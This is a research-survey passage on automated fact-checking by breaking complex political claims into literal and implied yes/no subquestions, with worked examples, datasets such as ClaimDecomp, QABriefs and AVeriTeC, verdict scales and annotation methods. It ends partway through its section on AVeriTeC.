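# Checking complex claims with yes/no subquestions, literal and implied

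## What it means to check a claim by yes/no questions

Fact-checkers judge whether public statements are true, and researchers in language technology try to automate parts of that work. Many of these statements are complex claims, meaning that their truth depends on several facts, some stated and some only implied. One way to check a complex claim is to break it into subquestions, which are yes/no questions whose answers should change how much one believes the claim. The checker looks for evidence on each subquestion, then combines the answers into a verdict, the label for the whole claim. The method is most interesting when a claim misleads even though all its figures are correct.

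Joe Biden made a claim of this sort in Pittsburgh on 31 August 2020, as the Democratic candidate for president. "When I was vice president, violent crime fell 15% in this country," he said, and added that the murder rate was now "up 26% across the nation this year" under Donald Trump. Valverde (2020), in *Fact-checking Joe Biden’s comparison of violent crime, murders data*, checked the claim for PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, and found data supporting both figures. The FBI's rate of violent crimes per 100,000 people was nearly 16% lower in 2016, Biden's last full year in office, than in 2008. The total number of violent crimes fell by only about 10%, so Biden's figure is right only for the rate. The 26% came from the crime analyst Jeff Asher, who compared murders in 25 cities from January to at least July 2020 with the same months of 2019. Asher did not adjust for population,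 but population changes so little in a year that the murder rate would have risen by about as much. The national rise for the full year was nearly 30%, according to a report of FBI data listed among the sources of a 2024 PolitiFact check.

Biden compared two different measures. His first number covers murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault together over eight years, while his second covers only murder over about seven months. Valverde supplied the numbers that Biden left out. The murder rate was 5.4 per 100,000 in both 2008 and 2016. Violent crime as a whole was "roughly even" between 2019 and 2020, according to Asher, and both rates had fallen in 2017 and 2018, Trump's first two years. The contrast is therefore between no change and a 26% rise if we count only murder, or between a 16% fall and hardly any change if we count all violent crime. Both contrasts are smaller than the one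 Biden drew. PolitiFact rated the claim "half true".

*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) opens with this example and breaks it into four subquestions. The wording below is from the paper's poster.

| Subquestion | Kind | Answer | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the crime rate fall by 15% during Joe Biden's vice presidency? | Literal | Yes | FBI rate of violent crime, 2008 and 2016 |
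| Did the murder rate in 2020 increase by 26% from 2019? | Literal | Yes | Asher's count in 25 cities |
| Is Biden comparing crime rates from the same time interval? | Implied | No | Eight years against part of one |
| Is violent crime rate and murder rate directly comparable? | Implied | No | Four offences against one |

Anyone can write a literal question from the claim's wording alone, but writing an implied question requires one of four kinds of outside knowledge that Chen and colleagues distinguish.

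A reader who has only the label "half true" cannot tell this claim from one in which the first figure is right and the second invented. The answers to the subquestions show that both figures are correct but the pairing is faulty. They also let a reader disagree with a specific part of the check. Someone who thinks murder is the best single guide to public safety can dispute the fourth answer and accept the other three. The distinction between a wrong figure and a faulty pairing matters especially for claims with numbers, because numbers make a statement seem more credible than it is. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) gives this effect as one reason for running a yearly competition on checking numerical claims.

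### The task and the properties of a good list

Chen and colleagues define the task's input as a claim *c* and its context *o*, meaning the speaker, the date and the venue. The input excludes the published fact-check because a new claim doesn't have one yet. The output is a set of *N* yes/no subquestions, **q** = {*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*_N}, which this report calls a question list. In the example, *c* is the pair of statements about crime, and *o* is that Joe Biden made them in a speech on 31 August 2020. Without *o*, a reader couldn't tell who "I" is or which year "this year" means. For *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 real claims, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) handle the same problem by having annotators rewrite each claim until it makes sense by itself.

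Two of the properties that Chen and colleagues ask for belong to the list as a whole. It should be comprehensive, so that the answers suffice for someone to judge the claim, and it should be concise, with no near-duplicates that seek the same information. The other two belong to each question. A question should be clear, and it should be relevant: knowing the answer should change a reader's belief about the claim. In terms of probability, relevance means that

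P(*c* is true | the answer to *q* is yes) ≠ P(*c* is true | the answer to *q* is no).

Comprehensiveness and conciseness conflict, and even the Biden list is debatable. Biden introduced the figures by asking who would keep voters safer as president, which suggests that presidents affect crime rates. Valverde asked criminologists about this, and they said that a president's influence is mostly indirect and that most of what affects crime is local. None of the four subquestions covers this, although "Do presidents have much influence on crime rates?" would be relevant. This is probably because Chen and colleagues work from the justification paragraph, the passage of a published fact-check that gives the main reasons for its verdict, and PolitiFact's ruling on Biden does not mention presidential influence.

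Relevance is also harder to measure than to define. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) train a model to write questions. They first asked a language model to rate each question's relevance, but it scored almost every one at about 0.9, including tangential questions and questions that led to the wrong verdict. They instead test whether each question is necessary by removing it and checking whether the remaining answers still yield the right verdict. To measure comprehensiveness, they have a model guess the verdict from the claim and the answers, without the source document. Necessity is a stricter standard than relevance, because a relevant question can be redundant. Either of the implied questions about Biden's claim is enough to rule out "true", so a checker might drop one and reach the same verdict, even though either one alone would change a reader's mind.

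### From questions to a verdict

A classical automated fact-checker checks a claim *c* as a whole. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the *K* documents most relevant to *c*, then predicts a label from *c* and those documents. Checking by subquestions adds one step before retrieval and another after it.

To check the Biden claim, the checker would first write the four questions, then search for evidence on each one separately. The question about Biden's vice presidency leads to FBI tables, and the one about 2020 leads to Asher's count. A search on the whole quotation would have to find both sources at once. The implied questions require the FBI's definition of violent crime and the dates that each series covers. The checker would then answer each question "yes" or "no", or "unknown" where the evidence does not settle it. Finally, a rule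 or a trained model would turn the answers into a verdict.

Working systems blur these steps. The system in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write ten questions per claim, sends each to a web search engine, summarises the most relevant documents and passes the summaries to a trained classifier, which picks the label. It never records a yes or a no. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which describes a competition on claims that combine pictures and text, keeps the steps apart: every claim in its dataset has a sequence of questions and answers, web evidence for each answer, and then a verdict. The order of the steps can also vary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that good questions often depend on evidence not yet found, and they expect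 a practical system to alternate between asking and searching.

### Verdict scales

PolitiFact uses six labels, in decreasing order of truthfulness.

| Label | PolitiFact's definition, in short |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but with important details missing or out of context |
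| Mostly false (formerly "barely true") | Some truth, but critical facts ignored that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

Chen and colleagues keep the older name "barely true". The scale measures more than accuracy. The upper four labels differ largely in how much the speaker left out, which is what implied questions cover, while "pants on fire" differs from "false" in how absurd the claim is. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, accepts in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complex check to one rating is subjective, but defends it as a service to people who will not read a thousand words.

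Researchers mostly use fewer labels. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, each labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". This scheme has since become standard, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). None of these labels fits Biden's claim well. There is plenty of evidence, and it supports both figures, but "supported" would still be the wrong thing to tell a reader. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 15,514 numerical claims from 45 fact-checking organisations, instead uses "true", "false" and "conflicting", and labels 23% of its claims "conflicting".

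Schlichtkrull and colleagues add a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to the three in FEVER. It covers claims on which sources disagree, and also claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context, which describes Biden's comparison well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) still uses a label set modelled on this one. The fourth label combines two different situations, but a list of questions separates them. If sources disagree, a single question has two answers, whereas a cherry-picked claim may have one firm answer to every question, with some of those answers going against the speaker.

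Some work uses only two labels. Roy Dipta and colleagues convert every dataset they use, including the one from Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper, to "supported" or "refuted", so half-true claims must be given one of those labels. Results on two labels are a poor guide to results on six, where a blind guess among equally common labels is right one time in six.

### Open questions and subclaims

Some question-based checking relies on open questions instead of yes/no ones. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) wanted to give human checkers background before they began, and they discouraged their question writers from asking yes/no questions. For the claim that Social Security was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where Franklin Roosevelt got the idea, their questions are what Social Security is, when Roosevelt implemented it and who invented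 it. Answers in their dataset average about 43 words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also lean towards open questions, and only 17% of the answers in AVeriTeC are yes or no.

Open questions suit searching, and they can turn up facts that nobody thought to ask about. Their answers are harder to combine, because someone still has to decide how a paragraph on Social Security bears on the claim. Chen and colleagues compared the two styles on 42 claims. Five raters per claim scored how much each set of questions would help in judging it, from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues' yes/no questions averaged 3.60, and Fan and colleagues' open questions averaged 2.88. The form of the question may not explain the gap, since the annotators also had different instructions. Chen and colleagues tied every question to the claim or its justification, which excludes general background questions such as "What are payday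 lenders?"

An open question can also assume part of what it should test. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. Asking which film won assumes that there were Oscars that year, but the first ceremony was in 1929. They would first ask whether there was an Oscar in 1928, and then whether a Bollywood film won it. Yes/no questions can have the same problem. One of Chen and colleagues' subquestions is "Did Obama cause the stock market crash when he was elected?", and a plain "no" leaves open whether the market crashed at all.

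A subclaim is a part of a claim written as a statement. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for catching unsupported statements by language models, gives the example of a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One subclaim covers the acquisitions and another covers their purpose. The checklist in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires each subclaim to be a complete sentence that makes one verifiable statement and includes enough names and dates for a stranger to search with it. Chen and colleagues do not require this of subquestions, which a reader interprets alongside the claim and its context.

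The grammatical difference between a question and a statement is slight. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, turn their subquestions into statements, with an error rate under 5%. It matters more whether the content is stated in the claim or only implied. Biden never said that violent crime and murder are comparable measures, so splitting the claim into its stated parts would produce two true subclaims and leave the "half true" rating unexplained.

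### Tools and measures

A few tools and measures recur in this literature. BM25 is a keyword search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for text length. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025), for example, takes the top 100 BM25 results for a claim and has a second model choose three snippets from them. An entailment model reads two texts and estimates how likely it is that the second follows from the first. Many also estimate whether the first contradicts the second.

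Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. It can make a system that favours common labels look better than it is, so many researchers report macro-F1. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of claims with that true label that the system labels correctly. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all labels. Chen and colleagues report a baseline that gives every claim the most frequent of the six labels. Its accuracy is 23%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.06, because F1 is about 0.37 for that label and zero for the other five.

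Mean absolute error is the average number of steps between the predicted label and the right one, so it needs an ordered scale such as PolitiFact's. Calling a "half true" claim "mostly true" is an error of one step, and calling it "pants on fire" is an error of three. Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper adds "soft accuracy", which counts a label one step off as correct, on the grounds that choosing between neighbouring ratings is a matter of judgement.

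Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate *p*ₑ. When a second set of annotators redid 100 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues obtained 0.619 with a version that treats the four labels as equally likely, which corresponds to agreement on about 71% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most of the claims being "refuted", was 0.503 for the same annotations.

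## Telling literal questions from implied ones

A subquestion is literal if someone could write it knowing only the claim. Chen and colleagues applied this test themselves, after their annotators had written the questions. One of their claims, from a Facebook post of 31 January 2021, was that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order "for all federal vehicles" to be electric. A reader can write the literal question "Does the executive order Biden signed require all federal vehicles to be electric?" just by rearranging the post. "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?" is implied, because the post never mentions insider trading. To write it, the reader has to know that a politician may hear of a policy before investors do, and that trading on such knowledge would be improper.

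Chen and colleagues applied the test to 285 subquestions from 100 claims and report averages of 2.15 literal and 1.02 implied questions per claim. These cannot both be plain averages over the 100 claims, because they add up to 3.17 and the actual average is 2.85. The percentages they give for the kinds of implied question are consistent with a total of 85 implied questions, which would be about 30% of the 285. Either way, a typical claim has about two literal questions and one implied one.

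Implied questions also share fewer words with the claim than literal ones do. Chen and colleagues measure this with ROUGE-1 precision, the share of a question's words that also occur in the claim, which averages 0.56 for literal questions and 0.28 for implied ones. In the Pelosi example, ten of the thirteen words in the question about the order also occur in the post, but only two of the seven words in the question about insider trading do ("the" and "stock"). Overlap alone doesn't determine whether a question is implied, though. "Is the United States the country with the highest percentage of gun deaths?" takes nearly half its words from the claim it checks, which is about the number of gun deaths. It is still an implied question, because whoever wrote it had to notice that the claim gives a number and not a rate.

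The test is imprecise because every reader brings some background knowledge to a claim. Someone who has followed arguments about share trading in Congress would think of insider trading at once, and might feel that the question was already in the post. In practice, a question is literal if rewording the claim is enough to produce it. Implied questions require knowledge from outside the claim, and the models that Chen and colleagues trained recovered far fewer of them than literal ones.

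### The knowledge behind an implied question

The four kinds of outside knowledge that Chen and colleagues distinguish are far from equally common.

| Kind | Share | Claim, in short | Implied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 38.8% | The stock market fell when Obama was elected and rose when Trump was | Did Obama cause the stock market crash when he was elected? |
| Context | 37.6% | Voting by mail means "thousands and thousands of people signing ballots all over the place" | Is there a greater risk of voting fraud with mail-in ballots? |
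| Implicit meaning | 16.5% | Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before Biden's order | Were the stock purchases improper insider trading? |
| Statistical rigor | 7.1% | No other country has as many gun deaths as the US | Is the United States the country with the highest percentage of gun deaths? |

Domain knowledge is knowledge of how a field works. The Obama question requires some idea of what moves share prices, and a question about a bill might require knowing the next stage of legislation. Context covers the circumstances of the claim, such as the events that led up to it, the speaker's party, or how common the thing described is. The remark about ballots is hardly a criticism by itself, and only someone who knows that people were arguing about electoral fraud can see what to check. Questions about implicit meaning spell out what the speaker implied. Questions of statistical rigor concern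 whether a figure supports the point the speaker uses it to make.

Two of the researchers independently sorted 50 examples into the four kinds and agreed with a kappa of 0.74. That figure doesn't cover the earlier choice between literal and implied. Some examples could be classified either way. The speaker who listed the market's reactions added that there is "an instant reaction on Wall Street", so the question about Obama could also count as spelling out what the speaker meant.

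The two implied questions about Biden's crime figures, on unequal periods and different measures, are not typical, because they seem closest to statistical rigor, the rarest kind. About three quarters of implied questions require the checker to know the field or the dispute around the claim. All the claims come from PolitiFact and mostly concern US politics, so the proportions could be quite different for medical claims, for example.

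### Four things "implied" can mean

Chen and colleagues classify questions by what the question writer knows. Linguists and argumentation theorists instead look at how the unstated content relates to the claim's wording. This relation matters to a checker because it determines how a "no" answer affects the claim. The Pelosi post contains examples of all four relations.

| Relation | Example in the Pelosi post | If the example is false |
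|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Pelosi bought Tesla stock | The claim is false |
| Presupposition | Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric | The claim rests on an event that did not happen |
| Suggestion | Pelosi traded on inside information | The claim may be accurate but misleads |
| Unstated premise | Pelosi knew of the order when she bought | The facts may stand, but they no longer support the suggestion |

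A claim entails whatever must be true if the claim is true. Questions about entailments are usually literal, but there are exceptions. For example, the claim that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States entails that Brazil has fewer. But only someone with some idea of where gun deaths are common would think of asking about Brazil, so the question is implied.

A presupposition is something the speaker treats as already accepted. Coppola, Cimmino and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Implicitness in Persuasive Argumentation*, give the example "The Prime Minister has to stop making false promises", which takes for granted that the Prime Minister has been making them. Someone who replies that the Prime Minister does not have to stop still concedes that the Prime Minister has been making false promises. Words such as "stop", "again", "the", "know" and "discover" often carry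 presuppositions. The linguist Lombardi Vallauri, in *Quanto siamo liberi di scegliere*, points out that "Make America Great Again" presupposes that America is no longer great, a claim he thinks Donald Trump's own supporters would reject if anyone asserted it.

Listeners often accept a presupposition without comment, which linguists call accommodation. Language models do it too. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked the model Llama whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right German party, did not favour permanent border controls between EU states. Llama replied that there were signs that many voters were angry about it, although the AfD does favour such controls. In the Pelosi post, the presupposition is in the clause that begins "the day before", which seems only to give a date. PolitiFact found that the post misrepresented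 Biden's policies as well as the purchases, so part of the misrepresentation was in that clause.

A suggestion, or "implicature", is what a listener works out from the words and the situation, assuming the speaker had a reason for speaking. Lombardi Vallauri (2016), in *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies*, describes posters from the 2006 Italian election, including one by the right that read "Inheritance tax again? No, Thanks". Literally, the poster only rejects a tax. But people don't usually refuse what nobody has offered, so a voter infers that the left wants to bring the tax back, although the left's programme did not include it. The left used the same device in "Without nursery schools, families can't grow", which is hard to dispute and suggests that the right would cut nursery schools. Speakers can deny a suggestion without contradicting themselves, but they can't do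 this with an entailment.

An unstated premise is a step that an argument needs and the speaker leaves out. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, define it formally. Let *P* be the stated premises and *c* the conclusion. The argument has a gap if *P* ⊬ *c*, meaning that *c* does not follow from *P*, and an analyst fills the gap by finding a set of additions Δ such that

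*P* ∪ Δ ⊢ *c*.

In one tweet from Pastor and Oostdijk's collection, the writer argues that nobody had proved that the covid vaccine would prevent infection, because Birx, an official in the US pandemic response, said so. The missing premise is that Birx was in a position to know. Adding "if *P*, then *c*" would trivially fill any gap between premises *P* and a conclusion *c*, so Pastor and Oostdijk also require additions to fit a recognised pattern of everyday argument. In this case the pattern is that someone in a position to know about a subject asserts something about it, so it is true. A checker can turn each part of the pattern into a question, such as "Was Birx in a position to know?"

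Premises and suggestions are easy to mix up when the speaker states neither. The suggestion is the conclusion the listener reaches, and the premise is something the listener has to assume to reach it. In Biden's case, the suggestion was that voters would be safer with him as president, and the premise was that presidents have a good deal of influence on crime.

A claim's entailments and presuppositions are usually clear from its wording, so questions about them tend to be literal. Most implied questions are about what the claim suggests or the premises it leaves unstated.

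### How listeners treat what is left unsaid

There is some evidence that listeners examine implied content less critically than assertions, which gives fact-checkers more reason to check it. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a 2020 analysis by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues of how voters responded to the Italian posters. According to their description, voters mostly did not challenge the implied propositions, but when pilot versions stated the same propositions outright, voters immediately resisted them and found them implausible. This would be very direct evidence, but it is second-hand. In a 2016 discussion of the posters, Lombardi Vallauri argues that blunt versions would have failed, but he describes no test on voters.

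Experiments also suggest that people are less likely to notice errors and contradictions when they are implied. Lombardi Vallauri's *Is a Contradiction Between Arguments Less Likely to be Noticed* (2026) used a Facebook post in which an Italian journalist had made two contradictory arguments implicitly. Half of the participants read the original, and half read a version that made everything explicit. The second group noticed the contradiction more easily. The experiment used only one post, and the readers' age and education also had a strong effect. In an older experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, which Lombardi Vallauri summarises, people watched a film and were then given descriptions of it that contained errors. They missed more errors when the descriptions presupposed them than when the descriptions asserted them, and the presupposed errors could later change what they remembered of the film.

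It is less clear why this happens. A common explanation is that people process presuppositions quickly and shallowly because they take them for old information. But Lombardi Vallauri (2021) acknowledges in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* that recordings of brain activity show more effort for presuppositions than for assertions. He hypothesizes that fitting new information into the background uses up effort that would otherwise go into judging it. Even if he is wrong, fact-checkers can act on the behavioural finding by deliberately searching for implied content, which they would otherwise overlook as other readers do.

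Political speeches contain many implied claims. In one corpus that Lombardi Vallauri describes, wording that implicitly conveys doubtful content takes up 21% of the political speeches and 0.08% of the university lessons. Coppola and colleagues analysed 846 Italian political speeches and found about 382 implicatures and 366 presuppositions per 100,000 words. A checker who looks only for implicatures would miss the presuppositions, which make up nearly half of the total.

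### Putting words in the speaker's mouth

The main objection to implied questions is that the speaker can reply "I never said that". The Facebook post does not accuse Pelosi of anything, and the person who complained about ballots "all over the place" did not use the word "fraud". Pastor and Oostdijk repeat a warning by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and colleagues that attributing unstated assumptions to people is dangerous, because the analyst may create a straw man, a distorted argument that is easier to refute. Macagno (2022), who studied the tweets of four political leaders, writes that implicit tactics are extremely difficult to detect and assess, and, more importantly, that such judgments are extremely difficult to justify. The objection applies to Chen and colleagues where they tie "implicit meaning" to the speaker's intent, which a checker cannot observe.

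The usual reply is that the checker is asking what an ordinary listener would conclude, whatever the speaker meant. Fact-checkers already judge claims this way. PolitiFact's definition of "mostly false" depends on the impression a statement gives, and *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gives language models the same definition when asking them to rate claims. PolitiFact's ruling on the Pelosi post also concerned the "false impression" of insider trading. A speaker's denial is only credible if the words have some other reasonable purpose, and it is hard to see why anyone would mention that Pelosi bought the stock the day before Biden's order except to hint that she knew about it.

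This reply is right about the standard, but ordinary listeners do not always agree on what they would conclude. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators read each of 1,482 tweets about covid or immigration and decide whether it left a premise or conclusion unstated. Even with written guidelines, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516, which is on the same scale as kappa.

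In the pilot rounds, writing the argument out seemed to make annotators' readings more consistent, though not uniform. Agreement rose from 0.018 on the first set of tweets to 0.454 on the third, after the researchers had annotators write each premise and the conclusion in separate slots and defined more narrowly which topics counted. Agreement then fell to 0.310 on the fourth set, and a later review found that one annotator's work was erratic.

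The objection also applies to fewer questions than it seems to. Whether the United States has the highest rate of gun deaths is a factual question, and the answer is useful even if the speaker never thought about rates. The difficult cases are those where a "no" would fault the speaker for something they didn't say. In those cases, the checker can record that the post suggests insider trading separately from what the evidence shows about the purchases. A reader who rejects the interpretation can still use the rest of the check.

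### The cost of doubting every presupposition

Even if listeners accept presuppositions too readily, checking all of them can make answers to ordinary questions worse. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, August 2026) compares asking a language model a question directly with methods that first look for false presuppositions, such as the assumption in "How old is the king of France?" that France has a king. Several of these methods extract each presupposition and fact-check it. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions.

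To estimate the overall effect, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions from chatbot users and found that about 13% contained a false presupposition. They scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores accordingly:

expected score = 0.13 × *V*_F + 0.87 × *V*_T,

where *V*_F is the average score on questions with a false presupposition and *V*_T the average on the others. By this measure, direct answering was the best method, although it rarely caught a false presupposition.

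Fact-checking was the weak step. Wang and colleagues gave the models correct lists of presuppositions, so the models only had to judge whether each one was true. They tended to reject whatever they could not verify. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple questions built from a database of facts, rejecting 281 of 300 false presuppositions and accepting 229 of 300 true ones.

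If 13% of presuppositions are false and a checker has the error rates from the cancer questions, about 83% of its rejections would be mistaken. Claims that reach fact-checkers probably contain more false presuppositions than everyday questions do, but even if half of their presuppositions were false, about 42% of the rejections would be mistaken.

The study is about question answering, not claim checking. Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, it mostly used small models, so stronger ones may well reject fewer true presuppositions. Still, every presupposition on a question list is another chance for a wrong "no". It is safer to include only those that someone has a reason to doubt and that would change the verdict if false. When a search finds nothing either way, the answer should be "unknown".

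### Drafting implied questions for a new claim

In an interview on 25 September 2015, Barry DuVal, a Virginia business leader, said the United States was the only major oil-producing nation with a "self-imposed ban" on exporting its crude oil. A checker could draft questions for this claim as follows.

1. Write the literal questions and set them aside. Here the main one is "Is the United States the only major oil producer that bans exports of its crude?"
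2. Find what the wording takes for granted, and ask about it directly. DuVal presupposes that there is a ban, and anyone could ask whether there is. Someone who knows that trade bans often have exceptions can also ask "Is the ban complete?"
3. Write out the argument, with one slot for each premise and one for the conclusion. Congress was debating whether to lift the ban, so a listener would probably conclude that it should. The argument seems to need the premise that other producers let their oil out freely, which gives "Do other major producers limit exports in other ways, such as by quotas?"
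4. Look for choices behind each number and superlative. Whether the United States is the "only" one depends on which producers are "major", so a checker can ask "Is this still true of the twenty largest producers?"
5. Test each question for relevance by imagining a "yes" and then a "no". "Is the ban bad for the economy?" fails, because DuVal's statement could be accurate in both cases.
6. Drop any question that only someone who already had the answer would ask. Chen and colleagues, who use this claim to instruct their annotators, advise against asking whether a small portion of US crude goes to Canada. DuVal did not mention Canada, and the fact-checker learned of those exports only by doing the research. The question about whether the ban is complete would lead a checker to them anyway.
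7. Mark the questions that depend on an interpretation of the speaker. Here that is the question about quotas, because DuVal did not say that other countries' exports were free of limits.

PolitiFact's two experts agreed with DuVal, and officials at the US Energy Information Administration knew of no other country with similar restrictions, so the answer to the literal question is "yes". But the ban was not complete, because of the exports to Canada, and PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly true". The questions about quotas and the twenty largest producers did not affect that ruling, so a checker short of time could leave them until last.

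## Writing reference question lists and scoring lists against them

Researchers need many claims with question lists written by people, either to train a model to draft such lists or to test how good its lists are. Because the model's lists are scored against these reference lists, any peculiarity in how people wrote them affects every score. The main collection of yes/no questions is ClaimDecomp, which Chen and colleagues published in 2022. QABriefs (2020) and AVeriTeC (2023) consist mostly of open questions.

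### How Chen and colleagues built ClaimDecomp

Chen and colleagues collected 6,859 claims from PolitiFact, covering all six of its labels. They dropped every claim with three or fewer verbs, because a claim such as "Approximately 60,000 Canadians currently live undocumented in the USA" usually depends on a single statistic. They also dropped claims without a justification paragraph. This left 1,494 claims, and annotators wrote question lists for 1,200 of them. Counting verbs is a rough test of complexity. "The United States has the most gun deaths of any country" has one verb but still raises the question of rates, so the filter probably removed some claims that call for implied questions.

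Fourteen freelancers applied for the work through Upwork. After a trial batch of 15 claims, Chen and colleagues kept eight, all with experience in literature or politics. They paid $1.75 per claim, or roughly $30 an hour, and limited each person to 200 claims a week so that nobody would write a large part of the collection.

The annotators read the claim and the justification paragraph and tried to work out which questions the fact-checker had answered. They wrote these as yes/no questions, used the paragraph to answer each one "yes", "no" or "unknown", and marked the passage that had prompted the question. Chen and colleagues asked them not to be too specific. If the fact-checker wrote that unemployment fell by 5% over six years, "Did unemployment fall over this period?" is better than a question that includes the 5% figure, because the fact-checker probably set out to answer the broader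 question. If part of the claim was not covered in the paragraph, the annotators added a question about that part. For example, it is unclear from PolitiFact's paragraph on Pelosi's Tesla shares whether Biden's order covered all federal vehicles, so the model annotation includes a question about this with the answer "unknown".

Two annotators wrote separate lists for each claim, which produced 6,555 questions, or about 2.7 per list. For the 800 training claims, 49% of the answers are "yes", 45% are "no" and 6% are "unknown".

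The annotators marked the justification paragraph as the source of 84% of the training questions and 92% of the test questions. Questions with this mark aren't necessarily implied, because the paragraph usually restates the claim, so annotators may mark it as the source of a question that anyone could write from the claim. In the validation set, 79% of questions have this mark, but only about 30% of the sample that Chen and colleagues later classified from that set were implied.

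### How far two annotators agree

Two people can split a claim into different questions that cover the same points, so Chen and colleagues compared the lists by meaning. For 50 claims, three of them marked each question whose meaning was missing from the other annotator's list. One claim was that a politician named Rick Gunn had caused half a million people to lose their health insurance by blocking an expansion of Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. One annotator asked whether half a million people had lost insurance, and also whether "a sizable number" had. The second question is only a weaker version of the first, but it counted as unmatched because the other annotator had not asked it.

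By this test, 18.4% of all questions had no match. In each pair of lists, the shorter one averaged 8.5% unmatched and the longer one 26.1%, so the annotators differed mainly in how many questions they asked. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using the longer list. The percentages are approximate because the three researchers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52) on what counts as a match.

The low share of unmatched questions is weak evidence that the lists are comprehensive, though Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. Both annotators had read the same paragraph, so the comparison shows that people extract similar questions from the same summary. Two people who had seen only the claim might have agreed much less. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also point out in their AVeriTeC paper that no one tested whether the answers are enough to judge the claim.

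### QABriefs and its tests with human checkers

QABriefs is larger, with 6,897 claims and 21,168 questions. Fan and colleagues had crowdworkers read the whole fact-check and write questions that reconstruct the checker's work. They ruled out yes/no questions and rephrasings of the claim, so "How do sharks move around?" was acceptable and "Is it true that sharks can walk on land?" was not. Other workers rejected poor questions and added missing names and dates. Workers then searched the web for answers, with fact-checking sites blocked. In a trial on 50 claims, several workers wrote questions for each claim, and about half of the questions were close paraphrases of one another. Agreement seems lower than in ClaimDecomp, but the two teams measured it differently.

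The two designs lead to very different lists. In 2018 a group called With Honor said in a television advertisement that Andy Barr, a congressman from Kentucky, "would let shady payday lenders take advantage of our troops" and had taken $36,550 from such lenders.

| QABriefs | ClaimDecomp |
|---|---|
| What are payday lenders? | Has Barr received $36,550 from payday lenders? |
| What's the maximum amount you can get from payday lenders? | Did Barr vote for legislation that would weaken restrictions for payday lenders? |
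| What percentage of US troops use a payday lender? | Are there any protections for service members using payday lending services? |
| | Has Barr's voting record directly affected protection for veterans against payday lenders? |

Someone could answer all three questions on the left without learning anything about Barr. This helps explain why the raters in Chen and colleagues' comparison preferred the ClaimDecomp lists, by 3.60 to 2.88 out of 5. They saw only the questions, and a 5 meant they could judge the claim accurately once they knew the answers. An average of 3.60 therefore suggests that they often expected even the yes/no lists to leave something open. The ratings varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 for both kinds of list, and none of the raters checked a claim.

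Fan and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 500 claims as true, false or in between, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a "brief" to read first. With a brief of questions and answers, their verdicts matched the professionals' 10% more often. Briefs also cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Graduate students who volunteered to check 100 claims were 4% more accurate with the questions and answers and took about 20% less time. Briefs that workers wrote helped more than briefs from a model, and a relevant passage from Wikipedia did not improve accuracy.

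The briefs also made people overconfident. About 45% of crowdworkers given a human-written brief never used the search engine, and those who skipped it were less accurate. Fan and colleagues do not claim that briefs would help professionals, who spend between 15 minutes and a day on a claim. They also did not test yes/no questions, so the experiment supports giving non-experts questions and answers but does not show which kind of question is best.

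### AVeriTeC and its safeguards against later evidence

Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 fact-checks and ended with 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. Up to five annotators worked on each claim, and none of them saw the same claim twice.

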